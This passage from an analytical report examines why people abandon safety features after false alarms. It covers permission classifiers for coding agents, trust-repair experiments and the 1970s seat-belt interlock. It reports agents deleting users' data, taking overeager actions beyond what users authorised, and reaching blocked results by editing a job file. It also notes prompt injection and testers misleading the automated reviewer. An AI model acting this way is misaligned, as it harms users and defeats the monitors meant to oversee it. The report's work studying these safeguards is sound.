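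Whether the organisation expects the failure to happen again may matter more. CrowdStrike could correct its update, and Baltimore County's schools thought retraining would prevent another police response. Vanderbilt expected false positives for as long as it used the detector. The cost of the alternatives also explains these cases well, and four cases are too few to tell which matters more.

Legal risk can push an organisation to keep a safety system or to drop it. A school that drops a gun detector may fear blame after a shooting, but keeping the detector risks lawsuits over false alerts. In November 2026, four students sued Omnilert, the school system and the county over the Kenwood incident (Eberhart, 2026, *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable*). They allege that the school system had no standards or protocols to protect students from false alerts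 (Griffith, 2026, *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips*).

A lawsuit may also lead an organisation to change supplier while keeping the same kind of protection. Signegy's *Kansas School Swapped AI Surveillance Tools to Escape a Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a school district sued by students replaced Gaggle, which scans students' emails and documents for signs of danger, with another monitoring tool. Signegy is a blog, and the claim that the district switched to escape the lawsuit is its own interpretation.

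### When AI companies change their own guardrails

Anthropic's decisions in 2026 are closer to AI safety in the narrow sense, because they concerned safeguards on its own models. In response to the outcry over Fable 5's hidden safeguard, Anthropic promised to make it visible rather than remove it. The company loosened its biology and cybersecurity classifiers only after months of complaints, so accumulated friction seems a likelier cause than a single failure.

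Three companies responded to a single reported failure by strengthening their safeguards. Anthropic trained a stricter classifier after the Amazon report, and OpenAI and Replit added protections after their agents deleted users' data.

### Failures that stay out of the news

Famous failures are a poor sample of all failures. CrowdStrike could afford large discounts and had governments' attention, while a small supplier might have lost most of its customers after a similar outage without anyone reporting it. News coverage can also exaggerate abandonment, because a university may publish a statement when it disables a detector but has nothing to announce if it keeps it. These biases work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger.

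Figures that cover every customer avoid part of this problem. CrowdStrike's retention rate accounts for customers who left quietly, although it doesn't show whether those who stayed removed Falcon from some of their machines. Suppliers' announcements are much less informative, because suppliers have little reason to announce cancellations. Omnilert (2026), for example, announced in June that an Ohio school district had adopted its software.

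Even public bodies can be slow to disclose such decisions. On 4 November 2025, two weeks after the Kenwood incident, Montgomery County Public Schools, also in Maryland, signed a contract to test AI weapons screening. It took about eight months to release the contract, according to Fox 5 DC's *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*, and did so after a request under the state's public information law. A private company usually has no duty to disclose these decisions, so if it turns off an AI classifier after one failure, people outside the company may never find out.

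## Which design changes make a false alarm cheap?

Before anything goes wrong, a designer can make false alarms rarer or make each one less disruptive, but many of the ways to do so also let more harm through. Companies with large code scanners faced this tradeoff years before coding agents existed.

### Warnings that developers act on

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes Google's three attempts to get its engineers to use FindBugs, the scanner that Susie gave up on. In 2006, a nightly scan listed its warnings on a dashboard, which engineers rarely opened. In 2009, hundreds of engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings but fixed only 16% of them, because many of the bugs were real but not important enough to fix. The team then posted warnings as comments during code review, when colleagues check a change before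 it joins the shared code. It gave up in 2011, partly because false positives had made developers lose confidence in the tool.

Google's next system, Tricorder, made it easy to withdraw a bad check. Each warning in code review has a "Not useful" button. If more than about 10% of the responses to a check are "Not useful", the team disables the check until its author improves it. In early 2018, people clicked "Not useful" about 250 times a day and "Please fix" more than 5,000 times.

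The 10% limit is a share of warnings, like the Coverity team's 20% target, but Google has its own definition of a false positive. A warning counts as an "effective false positive" if the developer did nothing useful about it, so a correct warning that nobody understands counts against the check. For example, about once a week someone complained that a particular check was wrong. It was right every time, and the team stopped the complaints by rewording the message, without reducing safety. Sadowski and colleagues admit that they chose 10% somewhat arbitrarily. The button data also leaves out people who ignore a warning without clicking anything.

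Google is stricter about checks that stop work. A check built into the compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, must produce no effective false positives, because a compiler error halts the build. Google would withdraw the classifier described in the first worked example under either rule, since about 82% of its alarms were false. But Google can be this strict because tests and human reviewers may still catch a bug that a disabled check would have found. When a developer disables a classifier, there may be nothing else to stop an agent from deleting a database.

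Facebook found that the timing of a warning can matter more than its accuracy. Its engineers first ran a scanner called Infer every night and assigned 20 to 30 of its warnings to the developers best placed to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, although the team believed that fewer than 20% were false. When Infer instead posted its warnings as comments on new changes during code review, developers fixed over 70% of the problems it reported. They explained that a warning about old code forced them to drop what they were doing and remember how that code worked. During code review, they were already thinking about the code.

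This wasn't a controlled experiment. The nightly list covered code already in the app, while the review comments covered only newly introduced problems, which may have been more worth fixing. Google's developers similarly rated 74% of the problems flagged by the compiler as real, compared with 21% of those found in code they had already submitted. Commenting only on new changes also leaves old bugs in place. Both companies counted fixes rather than how long developers kept using a scanner.

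### Checking twice before blocking

Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of false alarms by checking suspicious actions twice. A two-stage classifier checks every action except reading files and editing files inside the project. The first stage gives a quick yes or no and tends to block. If it flags an action, the second stage checks it again, reasoning step by step. Anthropic tested the stages on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

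| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would have fewer than one false alarm instead of 17. But the second stage can only overturn blocks, so it can't reduce misses. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite the history of shared code.

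In the earlier cost example, one action in 100,000 is dangerous and would cost $20,000. The first stage alone would prevent an expected loss of $18,680 but raise about 8,500 false alarms, so it would pay for itself only if each false alarm cost less than about $2.20. Adding the second stage raises that break-even point to $41.50. The second stage removes about 8,100 false alarms but allows another $2,080 of expected harm, so it is worth adding if a false alarm costs more than about 26 cents.

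The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected these actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that wrote synthetic attacks for it to catch. The main change gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but not whether the classifier also blocked more harmless actions.

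### A block that doesn't stop the work

Auto mode also makes each false alarm less disruptive, through a design Anthropic calls deny-and-continue. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route without trying to get around the block. A false alarm then usually means a retry rather than the loss of a night's work. According to Anthropic, about 10% of sessions at Gusto since mid-May have included at least one block, and all of those would have stopped early if a block ended the session.

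OpenAI's Codex works in a similar way. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions published by Trębacz and colleagues, the automated reviewer denied 7. The agent found a safer route after 4 of those denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. At 200 actions per working day, a developer would be interrupted about once every three weeks, compared with about 14 times a day under manual approval. OpenAI warns that the proportions depend on the work and the developer's sandbox settings. It also reports that Codex recovers from more than half of denials in internal use, which is consistent with the snapshot.

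The reviewer also misses some actions it should deny. In OpenAI's synthetic tests, it denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions caused by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a file or web page. People testing its defences also found ways to mislead it into approving commands.

Claude Code and Codex both limit how often an agent can be refused. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, or ends the process if it is running without a user interface. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex interrupts the agent after three denials in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. Deny-and-continue therefore makes failed runs less common but doesn't reduce the harm when one happens. An overnight run can still fail if the agent has only one way to do the job and the classifier keeps blocking it.

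Retries are limited because they also give an agent more chances to do something dangerous. If the classifier had a 17% chance of missing each dangerous attempt, independent of the others, an agent that made up to three attempts would get one through about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the classifier will tend to judge similar attempts alike and the agent has instructions to choose something safer.

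Sometimes a blocked action is harmless and has no substitute. Codex lets the user approve that exact action for one retry, although the reviewer can still refuse it. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, should never approve sending code or secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Either way, the user abandons the safety feature, if only for one command. A rule with no exceptions can therefore push people to bypass the feature where a miss would do the most damage.

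### Sandboxes that remove the need to ask

A sandbox can prevent false alarms by letting the agent work inside it without asking about each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports the 84% reduction in prompts mentioned earlier, which applies to the company's internal use.

When too many harmless actions reach the reviewer, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox instead of making the reviewer more lenient. A developer might give the agent access to one more folder, or allow the exact command that runs a project's tests. Claude Code ignores the broadest allow rules, such as the "python" one, while auto mode is on, so the classifier still checks those commands. The rules apply again when auto mode is turned off.

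A sandbox reduces safety because the reviewer doesn't check actions inside it. Codex, for example, can delete source code in its project folder without review. The sandbox's boundaries can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs after failures at these boundaries and along network routes it had deliberately left open.

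### How the figures hold up in independent tests

Auto mode did much worse in an independent test reported in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026). The benchmark, AmPermBench, contains 128 requests to clean up or restart things, most of them vague about what the agent may touch. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that has other jobs with similar names. The test checked whether auto mode correctly allowed or blocked each action that changed something.

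| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own tests | 17% | 0.4% |
| AmPermBench, all actions that changed something | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| AmPermBench, only actions that the classifier saw | 70.3% | 31.9% |

Ji and colleagues stress that their miss rates aren't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Most real work is more routine. But *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which introduces another benchmark of vague instructions, describes such instructions as common in operational work. A developer who manages servers may therefore see far more false alarms than Anthropic's average suggests.

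False alarms were also more common in high-risk settings. Auto mode blocked 9.2% of harmless actions in low-risk settings, such as a queue of test jobs, and 34.8% in high-risk ones, such as a production queue. It missed fewer dangerous actions in the high-risk settings, but still missed 74.7% of them.

Rates like these would also weaken deny-and-continue. If the classifier blocked each harmless action independently with a 31.9% probability, about 3% of runs of three harmless actions would end in three blocks, which is enough to bring back manual approval. A session would reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 63 harmless actions, compared with about 5,000 at a 0.4% rate.

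Some of the misses happen because auto mode lets edits inside the project skip the classifier. These edits made up 36.8% of the actions in AmPermBench that changed something. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for cancelling a job, it sometimes edited the file that listed the jobs, which had the same effect. In tasks about cleaning up stored files, auto mode missed 92.9% of dangerous actions. Anthropic exempted project edits to avoid slowing down ordinary coding, and because developers can review them through version control. That review works for source code but helps less when a file controls something outside the project.

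Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no permission checks. An AI model judged which actions were safe, and a person who checked 50 of its judgments agreed with 88% of them. Anthropic has changed the classifier since these tests, so its current error rates may differ.

### Running a command before judging it

Classifiers make both kinds of error partly because the text of a command may not reveal what it does. For example, the command `make clean && make` usually deletes temporary files and rebuilds a program. But the project's files define what "clean" means, and in another project it could delete the source code. A classifier that sees only the command has to allow it in both projects or block it in both.

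*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes running an agent's command before deciding whether to approve it. The paper's system, Caper, saves a copy of the agent's isolated workspace, runs the command with the network off and records what changed. An AI reviewer then compares a short report of the effects with the user's request. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them; otherwise, it restores the saved copy and tells the agent why.

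The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper's reviewer without the report of effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
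| Caper | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The last two rows are the most informative because the same AI model reviewed the commands in both. Giving the reviewer a report of effects reduced both harm and false alarms, which moving a threshold can't do. The report also let the reviewer tell the agent what was wrong. In one task, a deployment tool overwrote a source file, so the agent copied the files itself and finished safely. One caveat about the auto mode figures is that the researchers ran its classifier on an OpenAI model instead of Anthropic's own.

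Caper adds about half a second to each approved command and 1.5 seconds to each blocked one. More seriously, it can't undo anything that leaves the isolated workspace, such as an email or a payment, so the network has to stay off or under tight control. A malicious program could also detect that it was in a test run and wait. Neither benchmark included such a program, and the researchers themselves built the benchmark with safe twins.

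### Fallback to a weaker model

A provider that filters requests to a model can make false alarms less disruptive by having a weaker model answer the flagged requests, as Anthropic does with Fable 5. A long task can then continue, and the user may lose almost nothing on a simple question.

The safety risk is that the weaker model may help someone with bad intentions. It can also make a mistake in a long task that the user doesn't notice until days later. Clearly notifying users of the switch at least lets them know which work to check.

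A provider that uses fallback may also be tempted to accept more false alarms, since each one does less damage. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with both automatic fallback and an unusually wide safety margin. But ten fallbacks of five minutes each waste more of a user's time than one refusal that wastes half an hour. Under the accumulated-friction hypothesis, they might also be more likely to drive that user away.

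### Trial runs and staged release

A designer can find many false alarms before they disrupt anyone's work by running a new rule in log-only mode, which records what the rule would have blocked but blocks nothing. Google does something similar with new compiler checks. Its engineers run a check over the company's entire codebase, refine it and send developers fixes for the problems it finds. The check starts blocking builds only when the existing problems are gone. In a survey of developers who received such fixes, 57% were happy to have them, 41% were neutral and 2% objected.

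OpenAI compared its automated reviewer's decisions with those of users on Codex actions from March 2026, the month before the reviewer's release. The reviewer approved 99.1% of the actions that users had approved. This suggests that it would rarely annoy users, but it doesn't show that its decisions were correct, because users also approve some dangerous actions.

A log-only trial measures false alarms much better than misses. With a 0.4% false-positive rate, a trial of 10,000 actions would produce about 40 false alarms, enough for a reasonable estimate. But if one action in 100,000 is dangerous, nine trials in ten would contain no dangerous actions, so the designer has to add artificial ones, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Log-only trials also can't show whether an agent would recover from a block.

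A log-only rule protects nobody during the trial. If it is meant to replace an older rule, the designer can leave the older one in force until the trial ends. If there is no older rule, the length of the trial should depend on how much harm could happen in the meantime.

A staged release applies the new rule to a small group first, so a mistake affects fewer people. Anthropic first offered auto mode as a research preview on its Team plan, then made it the default for new sessions on individual and Team plans in August 2026. Enterprise customers could wait while their administrators reviewed the change. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, auto mode has been the built-in starting mode on every plan since version 2.1.283.

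The hot stove effect makes the early stages of a rollout more valuable, because developers who leave after a false alarm may not come back once the problem is fixed. If a new classifier wrongly stops 5% of overnight runs, releasing it to 1,000 developers who each start one run would stop about 50 runs by mistake. Releasing it to 100 of them first would stop about five, and the provider could fix the problem before the other 900 got the classifier. Those 900 would have to wait for the new protection, though, which could matter more than the lost runs if the classifier is meant to stop an attack already under way.

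## What keeps a safety feature in use after it has failed?

Better design makes costly failures rarer but doesn't eliminate them. After a failure, the provider or deployer can try to keep people using the feature by giving them some control over it, explaining the error, apologising, or making it easy to turn off only the part that failed. Researchers have tested the first three in experiments, though mostly with forecasts, advice and simulated robots. The evidence on off switches is observational at best and comes mainly from cars.

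### Letting users adjust the result

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey followed their 2015 experiments with four more in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In Study 1, 288 people predicted the percentiles of 20 high school students on a maths test. They were told that a statistical model was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, then chose whether its forecasts or their own would determine their pay. If they chose the model, some had to use its forecasts unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. Study 2 used the airline passenger task with 1,040 people, and Study 3 returned to the maths test with 816. The table shows how many chose the model.

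| What people could change | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% | 47% |
| Every forecast, by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | – | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 5 percentiles (5 ranks in Study 2) | – | 75% | 71% |
| Every forecast, by up to 2 percentiles | – | – | 68% |
| Any 10 of the 20 forecasts, by any amount | 73% | 77% | – |

People wanted some control but hardly cared how much. In Study 3, a limit of 2 percentiles attracted almost as many people as a limit of 10, and those allowed 10 used only half of that on average.

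In these three studies, people chose before they had used the model. Study 4 tested their choices after they had seen errors. In a first round of ten forecasts, 818 people either used the model's forecasts unchanged, adjusted them by up to 10 percentiles or adjusted them freely. They then learned how far off they had been and picked a method for ten more. Of those who could adjust the forecasts in the first round, 30% now chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 12% of those who could not. Only the people who could not adjust them became significantly less satisfied and less confident after learning about the errors.

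Limited control had little effect on accuracy. In the second round, people who could adjust forecasts by up to 10 percentiles were off by 17.9 on average, compared with 18.2 for those who used the model alone. Those who adjusted freely were off by 20.3, and those who ignored the model by 24.5. People picked their own method for this round, so careful forecasters may have favoured some methods. But free adjustment also produced larger errors than the model alone in the first round, when the researchers assigned the methods at random.

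This is good experimental evidence about forecasts, but it may not apply to safety features. Moving a forecast by 2 percentiles barely changes it, whereas a classifier either blocks a command or lets it through. Overriding a block is more like replacing 10 of the 20 forecasts. In Study 2, that option raised the share of people who chose the model from 47% to 77%, but the group given the option made forecasts no more accurate than those of people who could change nothing. A classifier with an override button might similarly stay switched on without protecting people much.

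In Anthropic's test with planted commands, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier blocked. If users could override every block and made the same choices, the classifier would stop only 137 of those commands, or about 15%. Real users might be more careful, because a block would warn them that something was wrong, while the testers saw what looked like an ordinary prompt.

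A safer option is to let users adjust what happens after a block. A developer could choose whether the agent looks for another route, waits for an answer or moves on to a different task, while the dangerous command stayed blocked. Since people in Study 3 valued even a trivial amount of control, this might be enough to keep some developers using the feature. This is only a plausible guess, because nobody in these experiments was adjusting something meant to protect them.

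### Explaining the error

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet et al., 2003) reports three studies in which students looked for a camouflaged soldier in slides of terrain. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

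An explanation can have this effect because it gives the cause of an aid's errors but not their frequency. Suppose a provider tells a developer that the classifier stopped an overnight job because it mistook a test database for a live one. The developer may find this reassuring whether the mistake happens once a year or every night. A provider that wants people to keep only the features worth keeping should therefore also give the error rate and say whether it has fixed the cause.

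More recent work also finds that explanations help, but the effect may be small. In *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory* (Han and Ko, 2025), 294 people in South Korea received three rounds of simulated investment advice. The second round's advice turned out to be wrong for about two-thirds of them. Half of this group then received an explanation of what caused the error, the system's limits and how to interpret later advice.

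| Experience | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No error | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error with an explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error without an explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

People who received an explanation regained significantly more trust between the second and third rounds. But both groups that saw an error finished at almost the same level of trust, so those who received the explanation must have lost more before they began to recover. Part of their larger recovery may reflect that lower starting point. The figures also appear to combine results for AI and human advisers, although the type of adviser made no significant difference to how trust fell and recovered.

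*Are you willing to forgive generative AI doctors?* argues that rebuilding trust takes a much larger increase than building it. Han and Ko's results don't fit that well, since average trust ended above its starting level even without an explanation. However, their participants had none of their own money at risk and couldn't leave after the error. The experiment supports using explanations to restore stated trust, but we can only guess whether they also prevent abandonment.

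### Apologies and promises

Experiments on apologies have produced mixed results. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* cites several studies in which a machine's expressions of regret helped people trust it again. But apologies may work less well after repeated errors. The University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot: I'm sorry. Human: I don't care anymore!* (2023) describes an experiment by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert in which 240 people worked with a robot that made mistakes. After each mistake, the robot apologised, denied responsibility, explained itself or promised to do better. By the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored people's belief that the robot was trustworthy.

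A larger experiment partly contradicts this result. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people check boxes that a robot fetched in a virtual warehouse. In four of the five groups, the robot fetched the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth attempts. After each error, it apologised, denied the error, promised to improve or stayed silent, depending on the group. Apologies and denials worked better on people who thought the robot could have feelings, and still worked on them after the third error. The effect of promises didn't depend on this belief.

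Developers probably don't think a command classifier has feelings, so an automatic "sorry" may do little for them. An apology from the company might work differently, but these experiments didn't test one. The effect of an apology may also depend on the kind of failure. *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* distinguishes failures of competence from failures of integrity, such as deliberate dishonesty. Anthropic apologised for hiding a safeguard, which users could see as dishonest. An ordinary false alarm is a failure of competence and probably needs a fix more than an apology.

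Effective apologies and denials can also mislead people. The robot in the denial group claimed to have picked the correct box when it hadn't, and some people trusted it more as a result. Esterwood and Robert warn that if a robot can't do any better, repairing trust in it may lead people to rely on it when they shouldn't. A provider could use such apologies and denials to keep more users while leaving them less safe.

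### Ways to switch a feature off

Some users will want to switch off a safety feature after a costly failure whatever the provider says, but the provider can still limit how much protection those users lose.

| Way to switch off | What remains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| One global switch | Nothing, until the user turns it back on | The user never does |
| Exception for a single rule | Every other rule | The exception covers more than the user realises |
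| Exception that expires | Every other rule, and later the exempted one too | It expires during a job, or users renew it without thinking |
| Feature that turns itself back on | Full protection from the next session | Users get tired of switching it off and find a permanent bypass |

An exception for a single rule works best when that rule causes most of the trouble. The classifier in the first worked example raised 40 false alarms and 9 correct ones. Suppose one rule produced 20 of the false alarms and 1 of the correct ones. A developer who exempts that rule removes half the false alarms and keeps 8 of the 9 correct ones, so precision rises from 18% to 29%. With only a global switch, the developer would have to lose all 9 correct alarms to stop the same 20 false ones. But the exception has to be narrow, like the single retry that Codex allows, rather than broad, like the "python" rules.

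An exception that expires does less damage if somebody forgets it. The best time for it to expire is probably when the job ends, because an exception that lapses at midnight could stop the overnight run it was created to protect.

A feature that turns itself back on reduces the hot stove effect, because people who switched it off in anger see it work again. In the earlier example, 1,000 developers each had a 1% chance of a costly failure every month, and 114 left within a year. They went without the feature for an average of five to six months, or about 640 months in total. If the feature had turned back on the next working day and the developers had left it on, the year's 120 or so failures would have led to about 120 days without it in total, which is less than six months. The benefit shrinks if people switch it off again each morning, and disappears if they move to another product.

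Evidence from cars offers little support for safety features that switch themselves back on. For the IIHS counts, researchers started cars at dealerships and checked which systems were on. A system that resets itself will be on even if the owner turns it off on every trip, so the counts can't show whether drivers accept it. Most drivers in the 2023 count also kept their lane systems on, although these don't reset themselves.

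Early seat-belt reminders show how a bypass becomes permanent. American cars from 1972 had a light and buzzer that came on again every trip if the driver wasn't wearing a belt. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), popular ways to silence the buzzer were to fasten the belt and tuck it behind the seat, or to tie a knot in it. Either method worked until the driver undid it, so the reminder stayed off on later trips too.

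### The seat-belt interlock

In response, from August 1973 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required new cars without automatic protection such as airbags to have an ignition interlock. The car would not start until the people in the front seats had sat down and then fastened their belts, so they could no longer get around the system by fastening or knotting a belt in advance. NHTSA saw the interlock as a temporary measure until automatic protection was ready.

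It worked at first. The Transportation Research Board reports a study that observed drivers at 138 sites in and around six cities.

| Car | Drivers wearing a belt |
|---|---|
| 1972 model, no reminder | 23% |
| 1972 model, light and buzzer | 25% |
| 1973 model, light and buzzer | 28% |
| 1974 model, interlock | 59% |

Another study, in 19 cities, found seat belt use of about 67% in cars with the interlock, but use fell as drivers disconnected or bypassed the interlock.

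Drivers objected to the interlock for several reasons. Many found the belts clumsy and uncomfortable, no state required people to wear them, and the sensors that detected occupants were unreliable. The interlock also prevented drivers from idling the engine or moving the car slowly without a belt. Some people disabled it, and others complained to Congress. Every time they started the car, the interlock inconvenienced drivers who didn't want to buckle up, so their opposition looks more like accumulated frustration than a reaction to a single failure.

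NHTSA had some warning from a trial it had funded with rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with an interlock, about 50% with a reminder alone and 23% with neither, but a third of the drivers with each system said they would disconnect it in their own car. Buzzers raised belt use in the rental cars but not in a separate study of privately owned cars, partly because people are less likely to tamper with a rented car. AI companies that test safety features on paid testers could overestimate their effect in the same way, since someone who uses a product for a few hours has little reason to look for a way around its safeguards.

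Congress banned NHTSA from requiring interlocks in October 1974, about a year after the requirement took effect. Owners could also legally disable the ones they had, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*. Public anger may not have been the only cause. Mother Jones (1977) credits lobbying by car makers and reports that some congressional staff believed Ford had written the amendment.

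The repeal also eliminated milder measures. Congress limited mandatory warning sounds to eight seconds, apparently without any evidence that such a short reminder would work. When researchers tested it in rental cars, 13.1% of drivers wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% with no reminder. The restriction was still in force 30 years later, although car makers could voluntarily add stronger reminders. Ford added chimes and flashing lights that continued intermittently for up to five minutes, and preliminary research found that belt use rose by 7%.

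People later accepted another form of compulsion, state seat belt laws. Belt use rose from about 14% in 1984 to about 75% by 2002, which the Transportation Research Board attributes largely to those laws and well-publicised enforcement. Belts had also become more comfortable. But interlocks were still unpopular decades later. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports a survey in which over 80% of people favoured stronger reminders and only 32% favoured an ignition interlock.

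The interlock shows that a government or company can prevent individuals from switching off a feature and still lose it for everyone at once, though a single case can't show that forced use always fails. Drivers in 1974 had few new cars without an interlock to choose from, so those who disliked it were left to tamper with it or complain to Congress. Users of an AI model can usually move to another provider, so a company that forces an unpopular classifier on them may lose customers before it faces any organised opposition.

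### Showing users the harm prevented

A provider could also tell users what a safety feature has prevented, which might keep them using it by making its benefits easier to see. No published experiment appears to have tested whether such reports keep people from abandoning a safety feature, so the case for them is only plausible. The nearest evidence is Jones and colleagues' finding that feedback helped people tell helpful AI advisors from unhelpful ones.

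A report covering one developer would usually list no correct blocks, because the classifier in the earlier cost example would make only one about every 30 months. A monthly message saying that the classifier had prevented nothing could convince the developer that it was useless. An organisation with 500 such developers would see about 17 correct blocks a month, enough for a useful report.

The report would also have to separate those 17 from the false alarms, of which the same 500 developers would get about 8,000 a month. A provider that announced "8,017 threats blocked" would be wrong about nearly all of them, and developers who remembered their own false alarms would know it. Someone would have to check what each blocked command would have done, perhaps with a trial run like Caper's.

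A deployer with many teams could test such reports by sending them to a random half of the teams and comparing how many in each half still had the feature on six months later. The most useful comparison would be among teams that had a costly failure during that time, because a report might make little difference to teams with no reason to turn the feature off.
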